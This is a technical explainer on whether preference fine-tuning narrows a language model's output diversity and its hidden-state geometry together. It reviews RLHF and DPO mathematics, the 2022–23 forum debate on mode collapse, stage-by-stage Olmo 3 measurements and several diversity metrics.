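# Does preference fine-tuning collapse a language model's internal representations and its output diversity together?

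## Preference fine-tuning and the claim that two things collapse

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model continues whatever text it receives. When asked "What is the capital of France?", it may respond with similar questions about Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers therefore train the model further before they release it as an assistant. In much of this later training, known as post-training, people, or AI models standing in for them, compare responses, and preference fine-tuning makes the kind they prefer more likely.

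The resulting assistants are more useful and, by many accounts, more repetitive. Ten stories from an assistant tend to resemble one another more than ten stories from its base model. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term from earlier work on image generators. It means that the output distribution concentrates on a few kinds of response where many would be acceptable. Inside the model, text is represented as long vectors of numbers, and some researchers suspect that post-training squeezes these vectors into fewer dimensions, which is called representation collapse. The first measurements do not fit the simple view that mode collapse and representation collapse are the same event.

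### From hidden state to response

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position, every layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, from the vectors that the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. The final layer's hidden state at the last position matters most here because it directly determines the model's prediction for the next token (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*).

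The last step is a single matrix multiplication. The unembedding, a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token, turns the hidden state $h$ into a list of scores $z = Wh$, one for each token. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax then converts them into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets when sampling. At $T = 1$ the model's learned distribution is unchanged; lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7 times as likely at $T = 1$ and about 55 times as likely at $T = 0.5$.

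The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

All variation between responses to one prompt comes from these draws. If the model puts 99% of its probability on a single token at each of fifty steps, it produces the same fifty tokens about 60% of the time.

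The next-token distribution depends only on $h$ and $W$, so post-training can change the outputs only by changing $h$ or $W$. But the hidden states can change without occupying fewer dimensions.

### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to imitate the responses, minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the response tokens. This is the pretraining loss, applied to a much narrower set of texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this approach at OpenAI with InstructGPT, using about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labellers. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the research institute Ai2, uses about a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

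Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a language model with a different final layer, which outputs one number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible under that formula:

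$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

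The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the current model's responses. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the model among responses that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves diversity, so that the model does not collapse onto single high-reward answers. The standard objective therefore already includes a term meant to prevent mode collapse, and the dispute is over how well that term works.

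This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's probability is its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Halving $\beta$ squares the exponential factor, so a weak penalty turns modest differences in reward into large differences in probability.

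Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution and removes the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward through the two models, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to a fixed set of comparisons:

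$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The gradient of the preference loss pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, and the same parameters produce both responses. Both probabilities can therefore fall during training while the loss improves, if the rejected response's probability falls further.

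Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. It doesn't use preferences, so it is a helpful comparison.

Most assistants go through several of these stages. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then on about a million preference pairs, then in a small RLVR stage. Reasoning models like DeepSeek R1 use far more RLVR, and Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. We can therefore infer little about which stage caused a difference between a finished assistant and its base model just by comparing the two. In the first public debate about mode collapse, people attributed the collapse to the wrong stage.

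### The forum debate of 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The post described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, the model gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, and often assigned more than 99% probability to each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42.

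Raising the temperature did not undo the effect. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it became more varied, which counts against the idea that training had merely sharpened the base distribution. Janus also rewrote parts of the answer about bugs and let the model continue from there, and the text usually returned to much the same closing sentence. Janus called such end points attractors. The post also includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that his colleagues had trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and whose stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

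Janus's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction at the top of the post. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. The best-known evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse therefore came from a model trained with a different method, although some of those samples may have come from models trained with RLHF.

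Conjecture's March 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not reappear. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The post suggested RLHF's KL penalty as a plausible reason, since ordinary fine-tuning generally has none.

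The correction was fair, but the test behind it was limited. Two of the four prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly random numbers when it simulated Python. The first version also compared against the wrong base model, which commenters caught. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities became less reliable after RLHF, and the follow-up conceded that this was a case of lower entropy.

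The most useful objection came from a commenter who doubted that token-level entropy was the right measure. It can be high even if every story ends at the wedding, because the model may have many ways to word each sentence. The commenter proposed comparing the meaning of whole responses using embeddings, which are vectors meant to be close together for texts with similar meanings. The follow-up's author had already tried this and given up, because the available embeddings put similar completions far apart.

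### What a narrower model costs

Losing output diversity most directly harms methods that rely on repeated sampling. Many systems draw several responses and keep the best one or take a majority vote, and researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose that only one approach to a problem works and the model picks it 10% of the time. Sixteen independent attempts then succeed with probability 81%. If training cuts that share to 1%, the probability drops to 15%, even though the model's most common approach may have become more polished.

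In creative work, the loss of diversity is hard to notice from any single text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and another in which writing essays with InstructGPT made their content less varied. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short entry on gwern.net, suggests that the problem persists because the default answer looks better and the sameness shows only across a large collection.

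The third harm is to people whose views differ from the majority's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT learned mostly the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Those contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) includes a proof that when a population disagrees, the optimal RLHF or DPO model heavily over-represents the majority. Such a model is also a poor tool for social scientists who want to simulate a varied population.

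### Four claims in one

The idea that outputs and hidden states collapse together bundles four claims, and each can fail without the one before it failing:

1. Preference fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs.
2. Preference fine-tuning lowers the effective rank of its hidden states, a soft count of the dimensions they use.
3. The narrowing and the loss of rank are linked, so that one implies, causes or predicts the other.
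4. Effective rank signals the narrowing early enough in training for developers to act on it.

The claim about outputs has the most evidence, but preference fine-tuning may not be the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage and found that, in one line of the models, SFT had removed most of the diversity before DPO began. Some narrowing is also intended, since the training should remove wrong answers.

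Li and colleagues' measurements of Tülu models cast doubt on the claim that preference fine-tuning lowers effective rank. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR, the only stage that used neither preferences nor examples to imitate.

Collapse in a model's representations and collapse in its output diversity could be linked in several ways, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) traces a severe output collapse, in which models repeat a single token, to an internal shift shared by all the hidden states. A shared shift does not by itself mean that the representations have lost dimensions.

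The claim about early warning is the one with practical value. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how the usual checks miss mode collapse during reinforcement learning, because reward rises, the KL divergence levels off, and each response scores well individually. Effective rank is attractive because developers can compute it from a fixed set of texts, without generating or judging any responses. But it still has to work better than the obvious alternative of sampling a few responses per prompt at each checkpoint and measuring how much they differ.

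## How much output diversity is lost, and at which stage of training

A model's outputs can vary in two ways, and post-training may affect one more than the other. Per-prompt diversity is the variation among responses to the same prompt. Researchers measure it by sampling $K$ responses to each prompt, scoring how much each set varies, and averaging the scores over prompts. Across-prompt diversity is the variation among responses to different prompts. A model that gives the same response every time it sees a prompt, but a different response to each prompt, has no per-prompt diversity but plenty of across-prompt diversity. The stories that ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt showed a loss of across-prompt diversity.

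Measuring a loss of diversity also requires a reference point, and most studies use the base model. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) instead compares outputs with the available training data for a task. In one example, a model writes only positive reviews of books that divided human reviewers.

### Measures of diversity

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, and divide the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number. Longer responses then score lower, because repeats pile up as the text grows. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length:

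$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct n-grams, $T$ is the total number of n-grams, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in $T$ uniform random draws.

Embedding distance compares meaning instead of wording. It is the average distance between the embeddings $e_i$ of each pair of responses:

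$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A score of 0 means that all the vectors point the same way. The Vendi score uses the same cosine similarities but expresses the result as a number of responses. It arranges the similarities in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides the matrix by $K$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

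The Vendi score is 1 for identical responses and $K$ for $K$ responses with no similarity. Two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a Vendi score of about 1.75. Effective rank applies the same formula to a covariance matrix of hidden states.

Entailment-based diversity measures whether responses agree. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity of two responses is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. Responses that imply one another score near 0, unrelated ones near 1, and contradictory ones above 1.

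Researchers need the model's probabilities as well as its text to compute token entropy. The entropy at each position is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$, and researchers average it over positions. It can stay high even when every story the model writes has the same ending.

These measures can rank the same responses in opposite orders. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, and one model answers "You should rent now" and "Renting is best today". All eight words differ. A second model answers "You should rent now" and "You should buy now", which use only five distinct words out of eight. The first model is more diverse by distinct words, but the second is more diverse by entailment, because its answers contradict each other while the first model's give the same advice. Embedding distance could rank either model as more diverse,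 since the second pair shares a topic and most of its words.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of output diversity with human judgement. Eleven annotators marked 105 pairs of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the same or meaningfully different. The rank correlation with the majority vote was about 0.8 for embedding distance and about 0.65 for differences in vocabulary. Language models acting as judges reached 0.90 to 0.94 when their instructions named the kind of difference that matters for the task, such as plot or genre in a story. Embedding distance did worst on questions with one correct answer, where its correlation was 0.43. It is a reasonable default for open-ended text, but small changes in it deserve little weight.

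### Early studies blamed different stages

The first systematic comparisons disagreed about which stage of training reduces diversity. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT with RLHF in *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF reduced both per-prompt and across-prompt diversity in text summarisation, by several lexical and semantic measures. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in instruction following.

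*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) measured diversity at each step of a controlled training pipeline. It found that SFT and reward-based training affected the diversity of next-token predictions differently from the diversity of generated text. Researchers who measure only one of the two can therefore attribute a loss of diversity to the wrong step.

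Karouzos and colleagues cite two later papers, one that traced the steepest drop in storytelling diversity to DPO and another that attributed the loss of diversity in reasoning tasks to SFT. They argue that none of this work separated the effects of the training method from those of the training data.

### One model family, followed stage by stage

Olmo 3 is well suited to that question because its developers released the model after every stage of post-training, in three parallel lines that start from one base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters:

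- **Think** learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million responses from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed again by DPO and RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. Its six variants come from reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model, with different rewards.

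The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and contested questions. Each model produced 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and most tasks had about 500 prompts. The researchers deleted the Think models' written reasoning before taking measurements, so the results cover only the final answers.

The table gives the change in per-prompt embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over all 15 tasks.

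| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both finished assistants gave far less varied responses than the base model. The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen samples from an assistant were equivalent to fewer than two different responses.

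The Think figures are strong evidence that preference fine-tuning is not always the main cause of lost diversity, but they do not show that DPO is harmless. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that Instruct still had (more than a third) and 4 of the 38 that Think still had (about a tenth). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had already collapsed so far that DPO had little left to remove.

Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first produced the Think SFT model, which had lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own SFT started from that model and, using the broader data, raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level.

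Reinforcement learning changed diversity little on average, but the changes were larger on particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's diversity fell 39 points in SFT, rose 21 in DPO and fell 37 in RLVR. In Think, RLVR slightly increased diversity on most tasks, mainly code and summarisation.

RL-Zero's 93% is high partly because reinforcement learning changed these models little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In creative writing, a judge model preferred them to the base model only about half the time. The exception was a variant trained longer on code. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from about 2% to 67%, and its responses there were slightly more varied than the base model's. So a large gain in accuracy does not always reduce overall diversity.

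The collapse does not show up in word counts. On creative writing prompts, Think's EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. Part of the EAD rise may reflect less repetition within each response, since EAD also penalises such repetition and base models are prone to loop. Entailment-based diversity fell less than embedding distance on most tasks. On contested questions, embedding distance fell by more than three quarters in both lines.

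Sampling temperature does not explain these results. Raising the base model's temperature from the matched setting of 0.6 to its recommended 1.0 increases its diversity, so the matched setting slightly understates the gap. Response length did not predict diversity. A more serious limitation is that Think and Instruct differ in several ways, including their data, their starting points and whether they reason in writing. The comparison shows that the same sequence of methods can lose diversity at different stages, but it cannot show that the number of data sources is the cause.

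Karouzos and colleagues tested one of those differences, whether the model writes out its reasoning, because doing so might itself push the model towards one answer. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer at once. On GSM8K the embedding distance stayed at about 0.05, while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Accuracy fell further on HumanEval. The researchers concluded that the collapse is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning recovers no diversity.

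That conclusion holds for mathematics and code, and roughly for open-ended prompts, but their summarisation figures suggest that the reasoning step accounts for part of the narrowing there. When the final Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning, its embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. However, the share of news summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to about half, so some of the recovered variety may be error.

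### Supervised fine-tuning can widen outputs too

The effect of SFT should depend on how varied its example responses are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this idea with the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $\pi$ over possible responses it is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

The collision ratio $R$ divides the model's collision probability by that of the target population. At $R = 2$, the model has half as many effective choices as the population. When $R$ is below 1, the model is more varied than the population. Because long responses almost never match exactly, the researchers scored their similarity from 0 to 1 instead of counting exact matches.

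They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which indicates mode collapse relative to the respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1, the human level. They then repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems. The models started at ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved them towards 1 from both directions.

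The paper also includes a proof that the gap in collision probability cannot be arbitrarily large when the model fits the target well:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. This bound is useful for a survey answer of one or two tokens. For a long response, the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

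These results fit the Olmo 3 pattern, in which two teacher models gave a narrow target and several sources gave a broader one. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested the effect of sources more directly and found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the collapse of the output distribution. These results don't show that ordinary SFT preserves the diversity of human writing, because the survey experiments used human answers as the target, whereas developers now train assistants largely on text from other assistants. A model that matches such data perfectly can still produce much less varied output than its base model.

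### How much of the loss is quality control?

A base model's responses differ partly because many of them are wrong, incoherent or off topic. Removing those responses, which few users would want, reduces measured diversity. If this explained the entire drop in diversity, mode collapse would mostly reflect an improvement in the answers.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that software can check. They measured embedding distance among all 16 responses and among the correct ones alone. If training reduced diversity only by removing errors, the distance among correct responses would stay the same. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and its last column divides the fall in distance among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

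| Task | All responses | Correct responses only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
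| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The objection is almost entirely right for HumanEval, but on the other five tasks most of the narrowing remains after the errors are removed. Karouzos and colleagues report broadly similar figures in their text for the share that remains, including 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics. The exception is MBPP, where their figure of 38% is well below what these distances imply.

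The HumanEval result may understate the base model's diversity. The method needs at least two correct responses to a problem before it can compare them, and the base model rarely solves these problems. Its figure therefore comes from the problems it finds easiest, which probably allow less variety. A measure of program structure also shows less diversity in the fine-tuned models' code. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

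The narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, though Think already scored 93% and had little room to improve. MATH-Algebra allows a fairer comparison, because Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero variant for mathematics both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and majority voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On questions designed around common misconceptions, majority voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception.

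Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity has little practical value unless the varied outputs are also good. They propose measuring effective semantic diversity, which in its simplest form is the number of distinct meanings among the valid responses, divided by the number of responses sampled. For code, they wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify only the form of the input. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on every test input, so no language model is needed to compare their meanings.

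Suppose diversity is scored as the number of distinct behaviours divided by the number of programs written. If a base model writes sixteen programs and four run, each behaving differently, it scores 4/16, or 0.25. If a preference-tuned model writes sixteen and fourteen run, with seven different behaviours among them, it scores 7/16, or 0.44, even though the base model's working programs are more varied.

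Shypula and colleagues compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama models. Preference-tuned models often looked less diverse on measures that ignore quality, but had more effective diversity in both code and creative writing. In the code tasks, their valid programs were less varied, but they produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh that loss. Some of the models came from different developers who used different data, so preference training may not account for the whole difference.

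The two groups' results are compatible, and which one matters depends on whether the user can check the outputs easily. A writer who asks for ten ideas and reads all ten is better off if most of them are usable. A user who can automatically test thousands of programs and discard the failures needs the rare approach that works. Less variety among valid outputs is a loss for the second user even when effective diversity rises.

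Jain and colleagues make a different objection, that the right kind of variety depends on the task. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but it should vary its answers when asked for a riddle. They sort prompts into eight categories and define what counts as a functional difference in each, such as a different strategy for a mathematics problem or a different viewpoint for a request for advice. In preliminary experiments with DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, functional diversity did not collapse and sometimes increased.

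This is a useful counterexample to the claim that preference training must reduce meaningful variety, but it is a weak test of how much diversity the whole process removes. The experiments ran for 1,000 steps and started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so much of the loss may have happened earlier. The finished models that Jain and colleagues tested showed little variety by default. At a temperature of 1.0, five creative responses from GPT-4o contained an average of 1.4 functionally different ones, and five from Claude 4 Sonnet contained about 1.5.

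Better prompting recovered much of that variety. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a new response with different creative elements, and kept its earlier responses in the context, the average rose to 4.6 out of 5. The model could still produce the alternatives but seldom did so unless asked, so mode collapse in this case describes its default responses, not the full range it can produce.

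Functional measures can also detect losses that the usual measures miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still lost diversity in emotional arc and type of opening under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Developers usually judge such methods by vocabulary and embedding distance, so a method can improve those scores while the stories remain alike in arc and opening. The researchers tentatively attribute the collapse to training that exploits and amplifies implicit preferences in the reward.

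### Narrowing without preferences

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no preferences, but it narrows outputs in several experiments. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and kept a running count of the different final answers each produced. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from each model as it was before RLVR.

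Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) at first solved training problems faster than repeated sampling from the original model, but it eventually solved fewer of them. The number of different answers also fell, even on problems the model had never solved. This is surprising because a problem with no correct attempts gives no reward signal, so the model's behaviour on it should not change. Song and colleagues conclude that narrowing on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. Quality control cannot explain this part of the loss, because the model had no correct answers to concentrate on for the unsolved problems.

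Different final answers are a crude measure when a problem has only one correct answer. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench from problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbouring points share a colour. A program checks each response and also identifies which solution it uses. The main score is the chance that two correct responses to a problem use different solutions:

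$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

$q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$. The score is the probability that two correct responses, drawn independently, use different solutions, so it does not depend directly on accuracy. A model scores 0.5 if it splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions and 0.18 if it splits them 90 to 10.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three RLVR methods on five types of problem. Diversity among correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The worst case was Python, where the number of test problems the model solved in more than one way dropped from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

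These losses are much larger than the average effects of reinforcement learning in Olmo 3. The measures differ, and an embedding model may give two different colourings of a graph nearly the same embedding. The tasks also differ, since d'Aliberti and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kinds of puzzle, while Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used a broad mix of prompts and Karouzos and colleagues tested the model on general tasks. RLVR can clearly narrow the range of a model's solutions, but the size of the effect in one setting is a poor guide to its size in another.

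Leading models mostly repeat the same few solutions to these problems. On a harder set of graph problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. More sampling helped little. Even 512 attempts per problem missed many known solutions and, on the Python problems, found less than 2% of the possible ones. On the three easier levels, seven leading models had an average diversity score of 0.23, compared with 0.57 for the most varied model with under 2 billion parameters, which answered far fewer problems correctly. The comparison includes only finished models, so it cannot show which stage of training reduced their diversity.

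High accuracy does not require this narrowing. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training the model on all of them equally. This improved both accuracy and solution diversity over the same RLVR methods without this step, at three model sizes and on all five types of problem.

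## Why training on preferences narrows the output distribution

Preference training would narrow a model's outputs even if it worked perfectly, because the optimal solution to the usual objective is a concentrated distribution. Imperfect optimisation and unvaried data can narrow the outputs further. Most of these causes act on output probabilities and can narrow the outputs without the hidden states losing dimensions.

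### The optimum that RLHF and DPO share

Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty. For one prompt, dividing it by $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \log Z - \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right]$$

where $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$. The term $\log Z$ is the same for every model $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course on post-training, calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted reference.

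The tilt depends on how large the differences in reward are. If raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $p$, a reward model that fits them perfectly under the Bradley–Terry formula has $r(a)-r(b)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO leads to the same ratio. Its expected loss on this pair is $-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$, where $u = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(u)=p$, and solving for $\pi(a)/\pi(b)$ gives the formula above.

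Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and raters prefer the first by 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model also splits 60 to 40. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the split is about 98 to 2. The table gives the preferred answer's share for other values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Raters split 51–49 | Raters split 60–40 | Raters split 80–20 |
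|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell write this result as $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. They note that developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. With more than two answers, $p$ becomes the share of people who like an answer best, if a single reward per answer can reproduce everyone's choices. If 55% of people favour one of four policies and the others get 20%, 15% and 10%, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the leading policy more than 99.99% of the probability, again assuming the reference model makes all four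 equally likely.

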